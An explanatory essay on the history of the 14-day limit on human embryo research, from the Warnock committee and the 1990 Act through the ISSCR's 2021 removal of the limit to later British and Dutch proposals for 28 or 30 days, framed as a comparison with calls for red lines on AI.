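# The 14-day limit on human embryo research, its relaxation in 2021, and the argument about AI red lines

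## How the 14-day limit was chosen and made law, 1979 to 1990

The 14-day rule bars scientists from growing a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days after fertilisation, or beyond the appearance of a structure called the primitive streak, whichever comes first. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional body, dropped the limit from its guidelines, which are influential but not legally binding, and did not set a new number of days. The change interests people who work on AI because many of them want red lines for AI, meaning boundaries that nobody may cross whatever the benefit, and the 14-day rule looks like a red line that held only until scientists had the technology to cross it. Whether that reading is fair depends a good deal on what the limit was for and whom it bound.

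### The first two weeks of an embryo

At fertilisation, the egg and sperm become a single cell, which divides into two, four, eight and so on. By about the fifth day the cells form a hollow ball, the blastocyst, with a small clump of cells inside it. Implantation begins towards the end of the first week, when the blastocyst starts to attach to the wall of the womb, and over the following days it sinks in. Most of the blastocyst's cells become the placenta and the membranes around the fetus. The fetus grows from a flat disc that forms within the inner clump.

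At about day 14 or 15, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears at one end of the disc. It marks the start of the body plan. From then on the embryo has a head end and a tail end, and cells passing through the streak form the layers that later become gut, muscle, skin and nerves. The disc can normally split into identical twins only until the streak forms. It can also fail to form a streak, in which case it stops developing. The embryo has no nervous system when the streak appears, and the first rudiment of one forms some days later.

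### The American proposal of 1979

The 14-day limit first appeared in an American funding dispute. In 1977 Vanderbilt University applied to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) for money to study in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the joining of egg and sperm outside the body. HEW's rules forbade it to pay for such work until an ethics board had advised on it. In July 1978, while the application was pending, an English woman gave birth to Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, and HEW's secretary asked the board to review the whole subject.

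The Ethics Advisory Board held eleven public hearings and received more than 2,000 letters and statements. In its report, *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), the board agreed that the human embryo deserves "profound respect", though not necessarily the full legal and moral rights of a person. It noted that many embryos die in natural reproduction. By one estimate presented to the board, 18% are lost in the first week after fertilisation and a further 32% in the second. The board found IVF research ethically acceptable, meaning defensible but still open to legitimate dispute, under certain conditions. One was that nobody should sustain an embryo in the laboratory past the stage at which implantation is normally complete, which the board put at 14 days.

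The board did not argue separately for the number when it set out this condition, which does not mention the primitive streak. The closest thing to a reason is in the testimony. The Catholic theologian Charles Curran told the board that truly human life is present two to three weeks after conception, or shortly after implantation, and that experiments beyond that stage raise insurmountable ethical problems. The philosopher Samuel Gorovitz cared about sentience, the capacity to feel, which develops much later, but he too preferred to stop experiments close to the point where cells begin to differentiate.

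Leon Kass, a physician and ethicist, thought that no such stopping point would hold. He listed the experiments he expected to come next, beginning with growing embryos beyond the blastocyst stage. He also made a logical argument. If modest experiments are justified because it is desirable to learn as much as possible about human development and only human embryos can supply the answers, then the same two premises justify ambitious ones too. A limit in days sets a date after which this argument no longer counts, without refuting it.

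The board offered its conditions partly as guidance to the committees that review research at American institutions. No federal statute followed.

### How the Warnock committee arrived at 14 days

The British government set up its own inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock in July 1982 and published the result, the Warnock Report, on 18 July 1984, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament. The public opinion that reached the committee's sixteen members was hostile. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, reconstructed the deliberations from newly released files, including a tally of letters that the members had in front of them in November 1983: eight in favour of IVF, 123 against IVF or surrogacy, and 284 against experiments on embryos.

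Organisations were more evenly split. *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) examines 97 of their submissions on embryo research and counts 33 in support, 36 opposed and 28 with no clear position. Several supporters wanted a time limit. Two Scottish medical bodies suggested 21 days, while others endorsed 14, which the UK's Medical Research Council had recently put in its own guidelines. The committee therefore chose a number that was already in circulation among scientists.

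It did so over two meetings. On 9 November 1983 the members spent a whole day on embryo research. The civil servants who staffed the inquiry had set out three possible cut-off points: the start of implantation at five or six days, its end at eleven or twelve, and 14 days. They also warned the members in writing that such limits tend to follow what laboratories can do at the time, and so "could be overturned by a breakthrough in technology". The committee's developmental biologist, Anne McLaren, had written a paper, "Where to Draw the Line?", on the stages of an embryo's growth at which a limit might be set. No copy has been found in the archives, but Franklin thinks the whole strategy probably rested on it. In December the members settled on 14 days. The minutes briefly record their reasons: scientists widely regarded the limit as reasonable, implantation would be complete, and the primitive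 streak would have just begun to form.

### The reasons, and how much each one supports

In its published argument, the committee began by asking how it is right to treat the embryo, rather than when human life or personhood begins, because it thought answers to the second question mix fact with moral judgement. It concluded that the embryo should have a "special status". The law should give the human embryo some protection, more than it gives to laboratory animals, but researchers could still weigh that protection against the benefits of their work. Hammond-Browning reads this as a gradualist view, in which an embryo's claim to protection grows as it develops, and notes that only one submission, from the Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis, had put that view clearly.

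If an embryo's protection grows as it develops, somebody has to decide when it is strong enough to stop research. The committee based its decision on individuation. Before the primitive streak appears, an embryo may still become one individual, two or none, so it is hard to claim that a particular person already exists. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, recalled that this argument persuaded most of the members. The philosopher John Harris objected that if an embryo matters because of what it could become, it has that potential before the streak as much as after, and the streak only shows how many people might result.

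A further reason was that an embryo without any nerve tissue cannot feel pain. The Maternity Alliance, one of the groups that gave evidence, backed 14 days partly because no neural development has begun by then. Warnock (2017) later described 14 days as the point after which the embryo moves faster towards having a spinal cord and a central nervous system.

The limit also had to be enforceable, which Warnock seems to have cared about most. She wanted it set in law, and a limit defined by a stage of development would have let any defendant claim that the embryo was unusually slow to develop. Each case would then have needed its own expert inquiry. A limit in days avoided this because "everyone can count up to 14", as she put it, and an inspector can check a laboratory's records against a calendar. Lawyers would call this a bright-line rule, meaning one with an easily checked boundary that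 leaves no room for judgement in the individual case.

These reasons do not support the number equally. Individuation ties it to within a day or so of 14. The absence of nerves would have allowed a somewhat later date, which may be why 21 days seemed reasonable to some doctors. Countability fits any whole number. The committee needed countability to make the law workable and the other two reasons to explain why the limit fell where it did. Warnock acknowledged this in a 2008 interview that Franklin quotes, saying that "the essential thing was to have a line" and that McLaren's biology provided a justification for it. Croft went further and called the justification "tortuous", because in her view there is no point at which an embryo becomes special. She also saw why the committee could not simply appeal to what laboratories were able to do, since that position would collapse once someone kept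 an embryo going for 21 days.

When critics called the limit arbitrary, Warnock partly agreed. The committee had a reason for choosing 14 days, which corresponded to a real change in the embryo. But it might have chosen a slightly different number, and no biological fact would have shown that number to be wrong. In her view, the number had to stay fixed once chosen so that people could obey the law and inspectors could enforce it.

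### Dissent and the slippery slope

Seven of the sixteen members dissented over embryo research. Three opposed all of it, holding that it is wrong to create something with the potential to become a person and then deliberately destroy it. The other four accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. Neither group was disputing the choice of 14 days over 12 or 20, and no time limit would have satisfied the three who opposed all research. The anti-abortion group LIFE shared those three members' conclusion but attacked their dissent as weak-kneed.

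A civil servant's memo from October 1983 records that Warnock, the chair, told staff in confidence that she saw no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage, though she seems to have accepted that public feeling called for controls and a cut-off. The limit was therefore her concession to other people's moral views rather than an expression of her own. She was sincerely trying to find terms on which people who disagreed about embryos could live under one law.

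Many of those people feared a slippery slope. The National Children's Home, a charity, asked how genetic manipulation could be confined to preventing disease once society had accepted it for that purpose. Others doubted that any limit would hold. Warnock recalled opponents of the 1990 legislation predicting that any fixed number of days would soon be disregarded, as they believed had happened with the limits on late abortion. She thought the comparison poor because, unlike growing an embryo for a fifteenth day, a late abortion can meet an urgent human need. But she took the worry seriously and thought that only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" could block a slope. On this view the rule's main merit was its rigidity, because a limit that experts could adjust for a good enough experiment would not have reassured anyone who already distrusted the experts.

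### The 1990 Act

The report recommended making it a criminal offence to handle or experiment on a live IVF embryo beyond 14 days (quoted in the Science Museum's *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab*). In February 1985 the House of Commons instead voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned research on IVF embryos altogether. The bill ran out of parliamentary time, and over the next five years opinion turned in favour of research. Hammond-Browning, following the sociologist Michael Mulkay, attributes this to a united scientific lobby and increasingly divided religious opponents. Hereditary disease, a minor theme in the early debates, also often became central to the case for research.

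According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, legislators voting on the government's own bill chose between prohibiting all embryo research and permitting it for limited purposes under set conditions. Research was already going on without binding regulation. The limit therefore also benefited the scientists it restrained, because it gave them secure legal permission for research before day 14 when a total ban was a real possibility. Warnock later told an interviewer, in remarks republished by BioEdge, that the 14-day cut-off was the only reason the proposals got through Parliament.

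The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 forbids anyone to keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak appears. It treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days from the start of the embryo's creation, not counting any time in frozen storage, so an embryo that develops slowly gets no extra time. The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses embryo research and inspects laboratories. The HFEA cannot license an experiment that goes past the limit, however valuable it might be, and only Parliament can change the limit.

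### Law in some countries, guidelines in others

By Franklin's count, more than a dozen countries, including India and China, limit embryo research to the first 14 days, and Warnock wrote in 2017 that most European countries had adopted the same limit. Canada, Australia and the Netherlands followed Britain in making it law, while China and Japan put it into government guidelines. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 bans destructive research on embryos at every stage, so the country never needed a time limit. The United States has no federal law on how long an embryo may be grown. Since 1996 Congress has refused federal money for research that destroys embryos, and privately funded laboratories have had mainly professional guidelines to follow, except in states with their own laws.

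This difference matters to the claim that "the 14-day rule" ended in 2021. A professional society can rewrite its guidelines when its members change their minds, without a vote in any legislature. Scientists who ignore such guidelines risk their reputations, funding and chances of publication. Breaking the Act is a crime in Britain, and the ISSCR cannot change that by revising its guidelines.

In 1990 no scientist could have broken either kind of rule. The American board had noted in 1979 that nobody could yet grow a human embryo beyond the blastocyst stage. According to Warnock, laboratories mostly kept embryos alive for three to five days, and until 2016 nobody had kept one alive for more than nine. Parliament had set its limit at least five days beyond what embryologists could achieve, so for the next quarter of a century the limit did not prevent any experiment they were able to run.

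## How the ISSCR came to drop the limit, 2016 to 2021

On 4 May 2016 two teams of embryologists reported that they had kept human embryos developing almost to the 14-day limit. Marta Shahbazi and colleagues worked in Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz's lab at the University of Cambridge, and Alessia Deglincerti and colleagues worked in Ali Brivanlou's lab at The Rockefeller University in New York. An embryo normally has to implant in the womb at about day seven to survive, so the teams had to find a way to keep embryos developing past that point without a womb.

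### The two experiments

*Human embryos cultured in vitro to 14 days* (Morris, 2017) traces the method to mouse experiments that Morris and others in the Cambridge group published in 2012. They grew mouse embryos in a liquid containing serum from human umbilical cords, on a gel coated with the protein collagen. About 80% of the embryos attached to the gel, and around half of those formed the cup-shaped structure that a mouse embryo develops as it implants. The group later stripped off the embryo's outer shell and let it attach directly to a plastic plate. They then switched it to a second liquid, which contained hormones and replaced the cord serum with a substitute because the serum varied from batch to batch. Early in its work on human embryos, the group taught the procedure to Deglincerti so that a second laboratory could reproduce the results.

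The human embryos attached to the plate and kept organising themselves without maternal tissue. They formed the flat, two-layered disc from which the fetus grows, a cavity beside it, and the beginnings of the yolk sac and placenta. The embryos in New York passed the landmarks of normal development on schedule up to day 12, according to The Rockefeller University's *New method allows first look at key stage of human development*. The University of Cambridge reported that Shahbazi's team followed embryos to day 13. The team held an HFEA licence and used embryos that couples had donated after IVF. Shahbazi cautioned that the system might not reproduce every aspect of development.

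Both teams then stopped, the New York team on day 14. Françoise Baylis, a Canadian bioethicist, pointed out in a 2021 essay republished by the Royal Society of Canada that the British team gave the law as its reason. The New York team had no such law and cited the ISSCR's guidelines. Baylis writes that both teams could have continued, but nobody had shown how much longer the embryos would have lived. Five years after the experiments, the ISSCR still said that culturing embryos beyond 14 days was not technically possible, but might be in the near future.

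### The call to revisit the rule

*Nature* published Deglincerti's paper alongside a commentary by the bioethicist Insoo Hyun, Josephine Johnston of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, and Amy Wilkerson, an administrator at the university where Deglincerti worked. They wrote that embryology was now "on a collision course" with the rule, according to The Hastings Center's *Call to Revisit a "Line in the Sand" Limiting Human Embryo Research*. In their view, policymakers had set the limit to give researchers some room while accommodating people who disagreed about embryos, and had never meant it to mark the moment when an embryo acquires moral status. They thought the limit had served that purpose well, and that it was sensible to re-examine the purpose now that scientists had reached the limit. Johnston added that a review need not overturn it.

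Warnock had wanted the limit to stay fixed. In 2018 she said she hoped nobody would extend it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule*.

The ISSCR published new guidelines in the same month as the two experiments and kept culture beyond 14 days on its list of prohibited research. *The change of definitions in a multidisciplinary landscape* quotes the ISSCR's grounds, which were that such experiments lack a compelling scientific rationale, raise substantial ethical concerns, or are illegal in many countries. The new results weakened the first of these grounds, because embryologists could now say what they hoped to learn after day 14 and name a method that might work. The results had no bearing on the ethical concerns or the laws. Robin Lovell-Badge, a geneticist in London who took no part in the experiments, said at the time that extending the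 limit was "not a question to be left to scientists alone", the Progress Educational Trust reported. He later chaired the task force that rewrote the guidelines.

Meanwhile other scientists were making embryo models, which are structures grown from stem cells without fertilisation that resemble an embryo. Some mimic a single tissue or event, while others imitate the whole early embryo, including the tissues that would become the placenta. By early 2021 several laboratories had made such models of the human blastocyst. A limit that starts at fertilisation is hard to apply to a structure made without fertilisation. A model can also start at a stage that an embryo takes days to reach, so its time in the dish is a poor guide to how developed it is.

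### What the working group argued

The ISSCR gave the question to a working group of scientists and ethicists, who debated it for 14 months. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021) is the group's own account. Most members favoured extending what they called "the redline", but some dissented. They all eventually agreed to remove culture beyond 14 days from the prohibited list. Brivanlou, whose laboratory had run the New York experiment, was a member.

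The main argument for the change was medical. Morris estimates that 60 to 70% of all embryos die spontaneously, largely because of defects in development. Biologists know little about the period between the second and fourth weeks, partly because many women do not yet know they are pregnant, so doctors rarely obtain tissue from it. Heart malformations and spinal cord defects also begin in the early embryo. The group thought that understanding such conditions would require growing embryos to about day 26 to 30.

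Another argument for allowing research past the limit was that scientists needed real embryos to check embryo models. A model is useful for studying the third week only if it behaves like a real embryo of that age, and the only way to be sure is to compare the two. Once scientists had checked the models, they could use them in place of embryos, so some research past the limit would reduce the need for embryos later. The group also hoped to spare laboratory monkeys, and noted that nearly all donated embryos are left over from IVF and would otherwise go to waste.

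Better culture methods made this research practical. Other teams had kept monkey embryos alive for up to 21 days, which suggested to the group that human embryos could survive past 14. The group did not treat feasibility as a sufficient reason to permit the research. It based its case on the benefits, which would require experiments of different lengths. An experiment on the primitive streak might need only a few days past the limit, while one on the heart would need about two weeks. That may be part of why the group did not propose a new number of days.

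Some members wanted to keep the limit for the time being. Scientists had only just gained access to the second week of development and had plenty left to learn there. The culture method still needed work, since it did not reliably maintain the yolk sac's cavity. These members also thought that scientists owed the public an account of what they had learned under the original compromise from research on the first seven days, and whether that research had helped any patients.

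### Where the 2021 guidelines put the limit

The 2016 guidelines had sorted research into three categories. In 2021 the ISSCR split two of them, which gave the following scheme.

| Category | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Exempt from specialised review | Routine work on stem cell lines |
| 1B | Researchers report it, usually with no further review | Models of part of an embryo |
| 2 | Allowed only after specialised review and approval | Growing human embryos up to 14 days or the primitive streak; models of a whole embryo |
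| 3A | Not permitted at present | Pregnancies from gene-edited embryos |
| 3B | Prohibited | Reproductive cloning |

Culture beyond 14 days is in none of these categories, as Sheetal Soni and Baylis pointed out in The Hastings Center's *Human Embryo Research Beyond 14 Days?*. The ISSCR addresses it only in a separate recommendation, in the guidelines chapter *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2021). It calls on national academies, scientific societies, funders and regulators to lead public conversations about such research. If a country has broad public support for the work, and its laws and policies allow it, a specialised committee could consider a proposal. The committee would weigh whether the scientific aims require and justify the extra time, and would make sure the researchers use as few embryos as possible. Clark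 and colleagues add that this review would take place under Category 2. The ISSCR updated its guidelines in August 2025 without changing the recommendation.

Press accounts were often simpler than this. Live Science's *Influential panel recommends removing '14-day rule' on lab-grown embryos* reported the panel's view that scientists should be allowed to grow embryos past two weeks. The Independent reported that the ISSCR itself would need to approve each experiment, but the guidelines leave approval to institutional, regional or national review bodies.

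Kathy Niakan, a biologist in the working group, told reporters that the change was "not a green light" for growing embryos beyond 14 days. She said doing so would be irresponsible, and in many places illegal, and described the guidelines as an invitation to discuss the limit with the public. Her account of the guidelines is fair, though their effects differ greatly between countries.

### A proposal to grow embryos to day 18

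Suppose a laboratory wants to grow embryos to day 18, to watch cells pass through the primitive streak.

In Britain, local law rules out the proposal, however strong the scientific case or public support. Parliament would first have to amend the 1990 Act, as the Los Angeles Times' *Change may allow scientists to grow human embryos longer* (2021) noted when the guidelines came out. Until it does, the ISSCR's change makes no practical difference to the laboratory.

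In the United States, a privately funded laboratory in a state without its own restrictions faces no statutory limit on how long it can culture human embryos. It would still need broad public support under the ISSCR's recommendation, which doesn't define such support or specify who should judge it. The review committee should include scientists with no part in the project, ethicists, people who know the local law, and community members from outside the institution. The committee would ask why the researchers could not use monkey embryos or an embryo model instead, and how many human embryos the experiment needs. If the researchers could answer their scientific question by day 16, the committee would have no grounds to let them continue to day 18.

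A careful committee might well refuse, simply because nobody had held the public discussion. But a laboratory that went ahead anyway would break no federal law, as was also true before 2021. The Baker Institute's *Moving the Line?* found that American scientists were reluctant to violate the old guideline. Under the 2016 guidelines, the committee could cite the 14-day limit as grounds for refusing, but now it has to form its own view of what the public supports.

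### The lines that stayed

The ISSCR kept other prohibitions in the same document. In Category 3B, scientists must not:

- transfer an embryo model to the womb of a woman or an animal;
- start a pregnancy with a cloned human embryo;
- transfer any human embryo to an animal's womb;
- transfer an embryo of mixed human and animal cells to the womb of a woman or an ape;
- breed together animals that may carry human eggs or sperm.

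The ISSCR justifies these prohibitions by citing a broad international consensus that the experiments lack a compelling scientific rationale or are unethical. Under Category 3A, it also rules out, for now, pregnancies from embryos with edited genes and the use of eggs or sperm grown from stem cells to have children. Almost all of these prohibitions concern starting a pregnancy, whereas the 14-day rule concerned embryos that would never leave the laboratory.

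According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the ISSCR moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted" in 2021. The change did not allow pregnancies from edited embryos, but the new label implies that they might eventually be permitted.

### Objections and replies

Baylis thought it was a mistake to remove the limit before asking the public. She argued that a real discussion could have led to keeping the limit or even shortening it, and that the ISSCR had no legitimate reason to act first. She and Soni found it ironic that the ISSCR dropped an international standard without public engagement in a document that promoted it. They quoted the embryologist Daniel Brison's warning that scientists who changed the rule without clear public backing would risk "being accused of changing the rules out of expediency". Three months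 before the guidelines were published, Matthews, Iltis and colleagues (2021) had also argued in *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* that consultation came before the limit was set and should arguably be part of any reassessment.

Alta Charo, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin, replied that nobody had debated the question before and that now was the time. Clark and colleagues noted that the ISSCR revises its guidelines only about every five years, so waiting might have postponed the discussion until 2026. They also warned against assuming that the public would agree to an extension.

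These replies explain why the ISSCR wanted a debate in 2021, but it could have called for one and kept the prohibition in the meantime. Hank Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford University, later observed that the conditions the ISSCR set seem to belong in Category 3A, which it had just created for research that should wait until people have settled the ethical issues. If the ISSCR had put embryo culture beyond 14 days in that category, it would have told scientists to wait and let everyone else know that the question was open. The critics' charge of haste seems fair on this point.

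Greely supported the new guidelines but objected that they set no end point. He asked whether scientists could take embryos to 20 weeks, or 24. He suspected that the ISSCR had been unable to agree on another limit it could defend, and he sympathised. He went through the possible markers himself, from the first nerve tissue to full term, and found no compelling place to stop before viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb.

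Greely based his alternative limit on the availability of other tissue. Few embryos between the second week and the fifth reach a laboratory. After that, more women know they are pregnant, so miscarriages and abortions can supply the tissue researchers need, which weakens the case for growing embryos in a dish. Greely tentatively proposed an interim limit of 35 days, when the embryo is about 8 millimetres long and has no plausible capacity to perceive anything. A legislature, regulator or similarly broad authority would first have to decide that research past 14 days was worth allowing, and a local committee would then judge each project. He would move the limit in either direction if the supply of tissue or the scientific need changed.

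One answer to Greely is that every project would have an end point, because the committee approves only the time that the science requires. Baylis favours limits of this kind, though hers would stop some experiments well before day 14 and let others run past it, once the public had been consulted. An inspector could enforce such a limit with a calendar, as with the old one. But the ISSCR's text does not cap how long a committee may approve, and Warnock thought a cap would reassure people who distrusted the experts. Daniel Sulmasy, a bioethicist at Georgetown University, went further and told reporters that "any sign of respect for the human embryo is gone". That is too strong, since the ISSCR still requires specialised review of all embryo research and the use of the smallest workable number of embryos.

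Baylis also feared that countries without laws would become havens for research that other countries forbid. In a survey she and Soni cite, 17 of 22 leading research countries allowed embryo research, and only 12 of those 17 had the 14-day limit. The New York experiment supports her concern, as the team there attributed its decision to stop to a guideline that had no statute behind it. The ISSCR can answer that its conditions apply everywhere and that journals widely follow its standards, so a laboratory that ignored them might struggle to publish. But an editor would now have to judge whether the public in another country supported the work, whereas under the 2016 guidelines the editor only had to check the number of days.

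## What happened to the limit after 2021

By December 2026, more than five years after the ISSCR dropped its limit, no laboratory appears to have published work on an intact human embryo grown beyond 14 days, and no country appears to have lengthened a legal limit. But the advice governments receive has changed. The ISSCR did not propose a new limit, but the Dutch and British bodies that later considered the question each did, first 28 days and then 30.

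### Where the law stands

The 1990 Act still sets the limit in Britain. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wrote in a 2026 briefing that researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, whereas until recently they could not keep embryos alive that long.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that sustained a human embryo beyond 14 days, although the HFEA has called this "increasingly possible". The law cannot fully explain the lack of published results, since a privately funded American laboratory could have tried the experiment without breaking any federal statute. Such laboratories may have worried about their reputations, or they may have tried and found that the embryos died.

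In August 2021, soon after the ISSCR relaxed its guidelines, the French parliament wrote a 14-day limit into the country's bioethics law. France updates that law periodically. In *Embryo research and stem cells in France*, Willows (2026) considers what the next update might mean for research on embryos and embryo models.

Neither of the two embryo bills before the Dutch parliament would lengthen the 14-day limit. The lower house has passed both and the Senate is considering them, according to *The Dutch Embryo Act at a crossroads*, published by the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity. One would let scientists create embryos for research, which the Netherlands has banned since 2002. The other would extend the legal definition of an embryo, and with it the limit, to any embryo model that could reasonably be expected to develop like a fertilised embryo through the stage when the primitive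 streak forms.

Australia already applies its limit to some embryo models. *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells* recounts how, in 2020, researchers told the national licensing committee that they had made embryo-like structures from reprogrammed body cells. The committee stopped the experiments while it considered the matter, then decided that the structures were embryos under Australian law. Its first licence, issued in October 2022, capped the number of models at 117,010 and required the researchers to stop before day 14, or earlier if a primitive streak began to form. The Nuffield Council thinks this reading of the law has effectively halted the field in Australia. It wants the British Parliament to state that models are not embryos and to make it illegal to implant a model.

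The ISSCR has also become stricter about embryo models. Its 2021 guidelines usually required no further review for models of only part of an embryo. In August 2025 it dropped the distinction between partial and complete models, and said every three-dimensional model needs a clear scientific rationale, a defined end point and suitable oversight. It also prohibited growing a model to the point where it might survive as a baby. It did not change its position on real embryos.

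### The return of a number

In *The 14-day rule in the Dutch Embryo Act* (2023), the Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended a limit of 28 days. The Council weighed how much protection an embryo deserves, how important research after day 14 would be, and what society thinks. According to PET's account of the advice, the Council found no clear threshold in the embryo's moral status until a late stage of development. It therefore proposed 28 days as a pragmatic limit. According to *Reconsidering the 14-day rule in human embryo research* (2024), the Council also wanted the same rules to cover complete embryo models. The Dutch government has decided to hold a public dialogue, expected in 2027, before it responds.

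The HFEA's board also settled on 28 days in November 2024. Its chief executive gave the board's reasons in a speech, *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*. The board accepted that scientists still had plenty to learn about the first 14 days, but did not think they had to finish studying that period first, because studying the next two weeks would answer different questions, such as how congenital diseases begin. It also argued that, since embryo research is lawful, it is ethical to get as much value as possible from each embryo. That argument would also apply on day 40, so it does not justify stopping at day 28. The board kept an upper limit anyway, as a matter of principle.

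The HFEA proposed case-by-case review within that limit. A British laboratory that wanted to watch cells pass through the primitive streak until day 18 would have to persuade a licence committee that it needed 18 days. Thompson said the general principle should be to grow embryos for the shortest time needed to answer the research question. The plan combines committee review, as the ISSCR recommended, with a ceiling that the committee could not raise, as Warnock wanted.

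In July 2025 *Nature* published *Human embryo research* by De Los Angeles, Benvenisty and colleagues (2025), a road map to a 28-day limit. Its authors include Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, whose laboratory ran the Cambridge experiment in 2016, and Robin Lovell-Badge, who chaired the ISSCR's task force. *Weekly reads* (2025), a post on a stem cell blog, quotes their view that "there are good reasons to draw the line at 28 days". The blogger, a long-standing ISSCR member, had thought it unnecessarily risky to drop the old limit without a clear replacement.

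One reason the road map gives for 28 days is that the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes at about that time. Its closure gives scientists a visible point at which to stop. It also completes a process they badly want to observe, because a tube that fails to close properly can cause spina bifida. Another common reason is the supply of tissue. *Human embryo research*, a note from the British law firm Bristows, explains that donated fetal tissue becomes available only after day 28, which leaves the two weeks before then as a "black box".

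These reasons differ from the ones the Warnock committee gave. Its main argument, that an earlier embryo might still become twins, cannot justify any date after the primitive streak appears. The committee could also say that a 14-day embryo has no nerve tissue, which is no longer true at 28 days. Supporters can still say that a 28-day embryo cannot feel anything, but this would remain true for some time afterwards. *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* bases its limits on sentience and would allow models to develop, with extra oversight, to the equivalent of day 56, which it places well before the earliest debated threshold for sentience.

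The choice of 28 days therefore depends mostly on what scientists need. The argument from tissue supply supports that number only roughly, since Hank Greely used similar reasoning to support 35 days. The neural tube makes 28 days less arbitrary, though a laboratory that wanted to confirm the tube had closed normally might well ask for another day or two.

### The Nuffield Council's review

The Nuffield Council began its review of the rule in early 2025 with a grant from Wellcome, a foundation that funds health research. Danielle Hamm, the Council's director, said at the launch that the fundamental ethical considerations might be largely unchanged since the 1990 Act, but that advances in science and changing social norms could affect how people weigh them.

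The Council's plan had four phases. The first reviewed what embryo research could achieve in the short, medium and long term, and the second reviewed the ethics. The third was a public dialogue, scheduled to run until May 2026. In the fourth, a working group from several disciplines used all this evidence to compare policy options, aiming to produce a consensus report.

The Council describes the dialogue's two parts in *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026). The first was a set of "community conversations" with 135 people, including members of groups typically under-represented in medical research and people with relevant personal experience. These conversations helped the organisers prepare materials for the second part, a citizens' summit of about 110 people. The polling company Ipsos recruited the summit's members from its standing panel to reflect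 the UK population. They met six times over two months, four times online and twice in person, and spent 25 hours learning about embryo research, deliberating and reaching conclusions.

The organisers wrote fictional scenes about possible futures to get participants to consider how a change in the rule might affect ordinary life. The Council's *Public dialogue* page has recordings of nine of them, covering three possible approaches to the rule. In one, a Christian father and daughter disagree about embryo research at the kitchen table. In another, a woman talks to her aunt, a doctor, about new research into recurrent miscarriage. Stories like these make an unfamiliar subject easier to discuss, but they can also influence participants' views, since a listener may find it easier to sympathise with a woman who has miscarried than with an embryo. Beckett, Franklin and Rugg-Gunn (2025), in *Identifying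 enabling strategies for effective public dialogue in human embryo research*, stress that organisers need to run such discussions with special care because the subject is complex and sensitive.

The Council said in its 2026 briefing that it did not aim to advocate a particular outcome, but in its final report, published that December, it recommended that the UK extend the limit to 30 days. The Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, collected responses in *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body recommending extension*, dated 8 December. Lovell-Badge welcomed the proposal and its requirement for robust review and oversight. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, said that 30 days would let scientists observe the stages at which congenital conditions, stillbirth and miscarriage arise. She thought the summit was small but in line with what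 people expect of such exercises. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, objected that the public had heard about the benefits from the scientists who stood to gain.

The extra two days make little practical difference and match the upper end of the ISSCR working group's 2021 estimate of what scientists would need.

### What the public thinks

The summit shows how about 110 people responded after 25 hours of discussion. Polls reach far more people, but those people have usually thought about the question for only a minute or so. In February 2026 Ipsos surveyed 8,688 people online in four countries for PET's *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026). On average across the countries, 46% supported research on human embryos and 20% opposed it. Ipsos then put questions about the 14-day limit only to people who supported the research or were neutral.

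| Country | Limit too long | About right | Too short | Don't know | 28 days justified to find treatments for congenital disease | No reason would justify 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 7% | 56% | 11% | 23% | 47% | 10% |
| Netherlands | 6% | 46% | 19% | 29% | 47% | 11% |
| Spain | 10% | 52% | 10% | 27% | 42% | 7% |
| Italy | 8% | 50% | 10% | 30% | 37% | 11% |

Both sides can find support in this table. Most of the British respondents were content with 14 days, and only about one in nine thought the limit too short. Yet only one in ten rejected an extension to 28 days for all the reasons listed. The wording of the last question probably explains some of this gap. It asked which possible benefits would justify an extension, without saying how likely they were. A person could agree that a treatment for congenital disease would justify two more weeks but doubt that the extra time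 would lead to one.

The poll suggests that people who accept embryo research see little need for a longer limit but would not strongly oppose one. British respondents have become somewhat more receptive. In 2022, 39% chose new treatments as a sufficient reason to extend the limit, and 47% did in 2026. These results only weakly support the HFEA's 2024 statement that a majority seemed to favour a well-regulated extension. PET, which wants the limit extended, concluded from its own poll that advocates need to make their case "as clearly and as publicly as possible".

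Ipsos did not ask opponents of embryo research about the limit, so the table leaves out the people most likely to resist extending it. Right To Life UK, which campaigns against all experiments on human embryos, has warned that the HFEA's proposals could bring the greatest changes to the law on embryos since 2008.

### The case for leaving the line where it is

Supporters of a longer limit mostly cite medical benefits. PET's director, Sarah Norcross, added that the current rule discourages even projects that would stop shortly before day 14, because researchers struggle to get permission and funding for them. A later limit would therefore also help research on earlier stages.

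The case for keeping 14 days depends less on biology than on trust. *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* describes the fixed limit as crucial to the broad public support for embryo research. It stops every experiment before the embryo reaches the stages to which many people would object, and nobody has to agree on which features of those stages matter. (The paper thinks that a count of days suits models badly, because a model can skip stages or develop at an unpredictable pace.)

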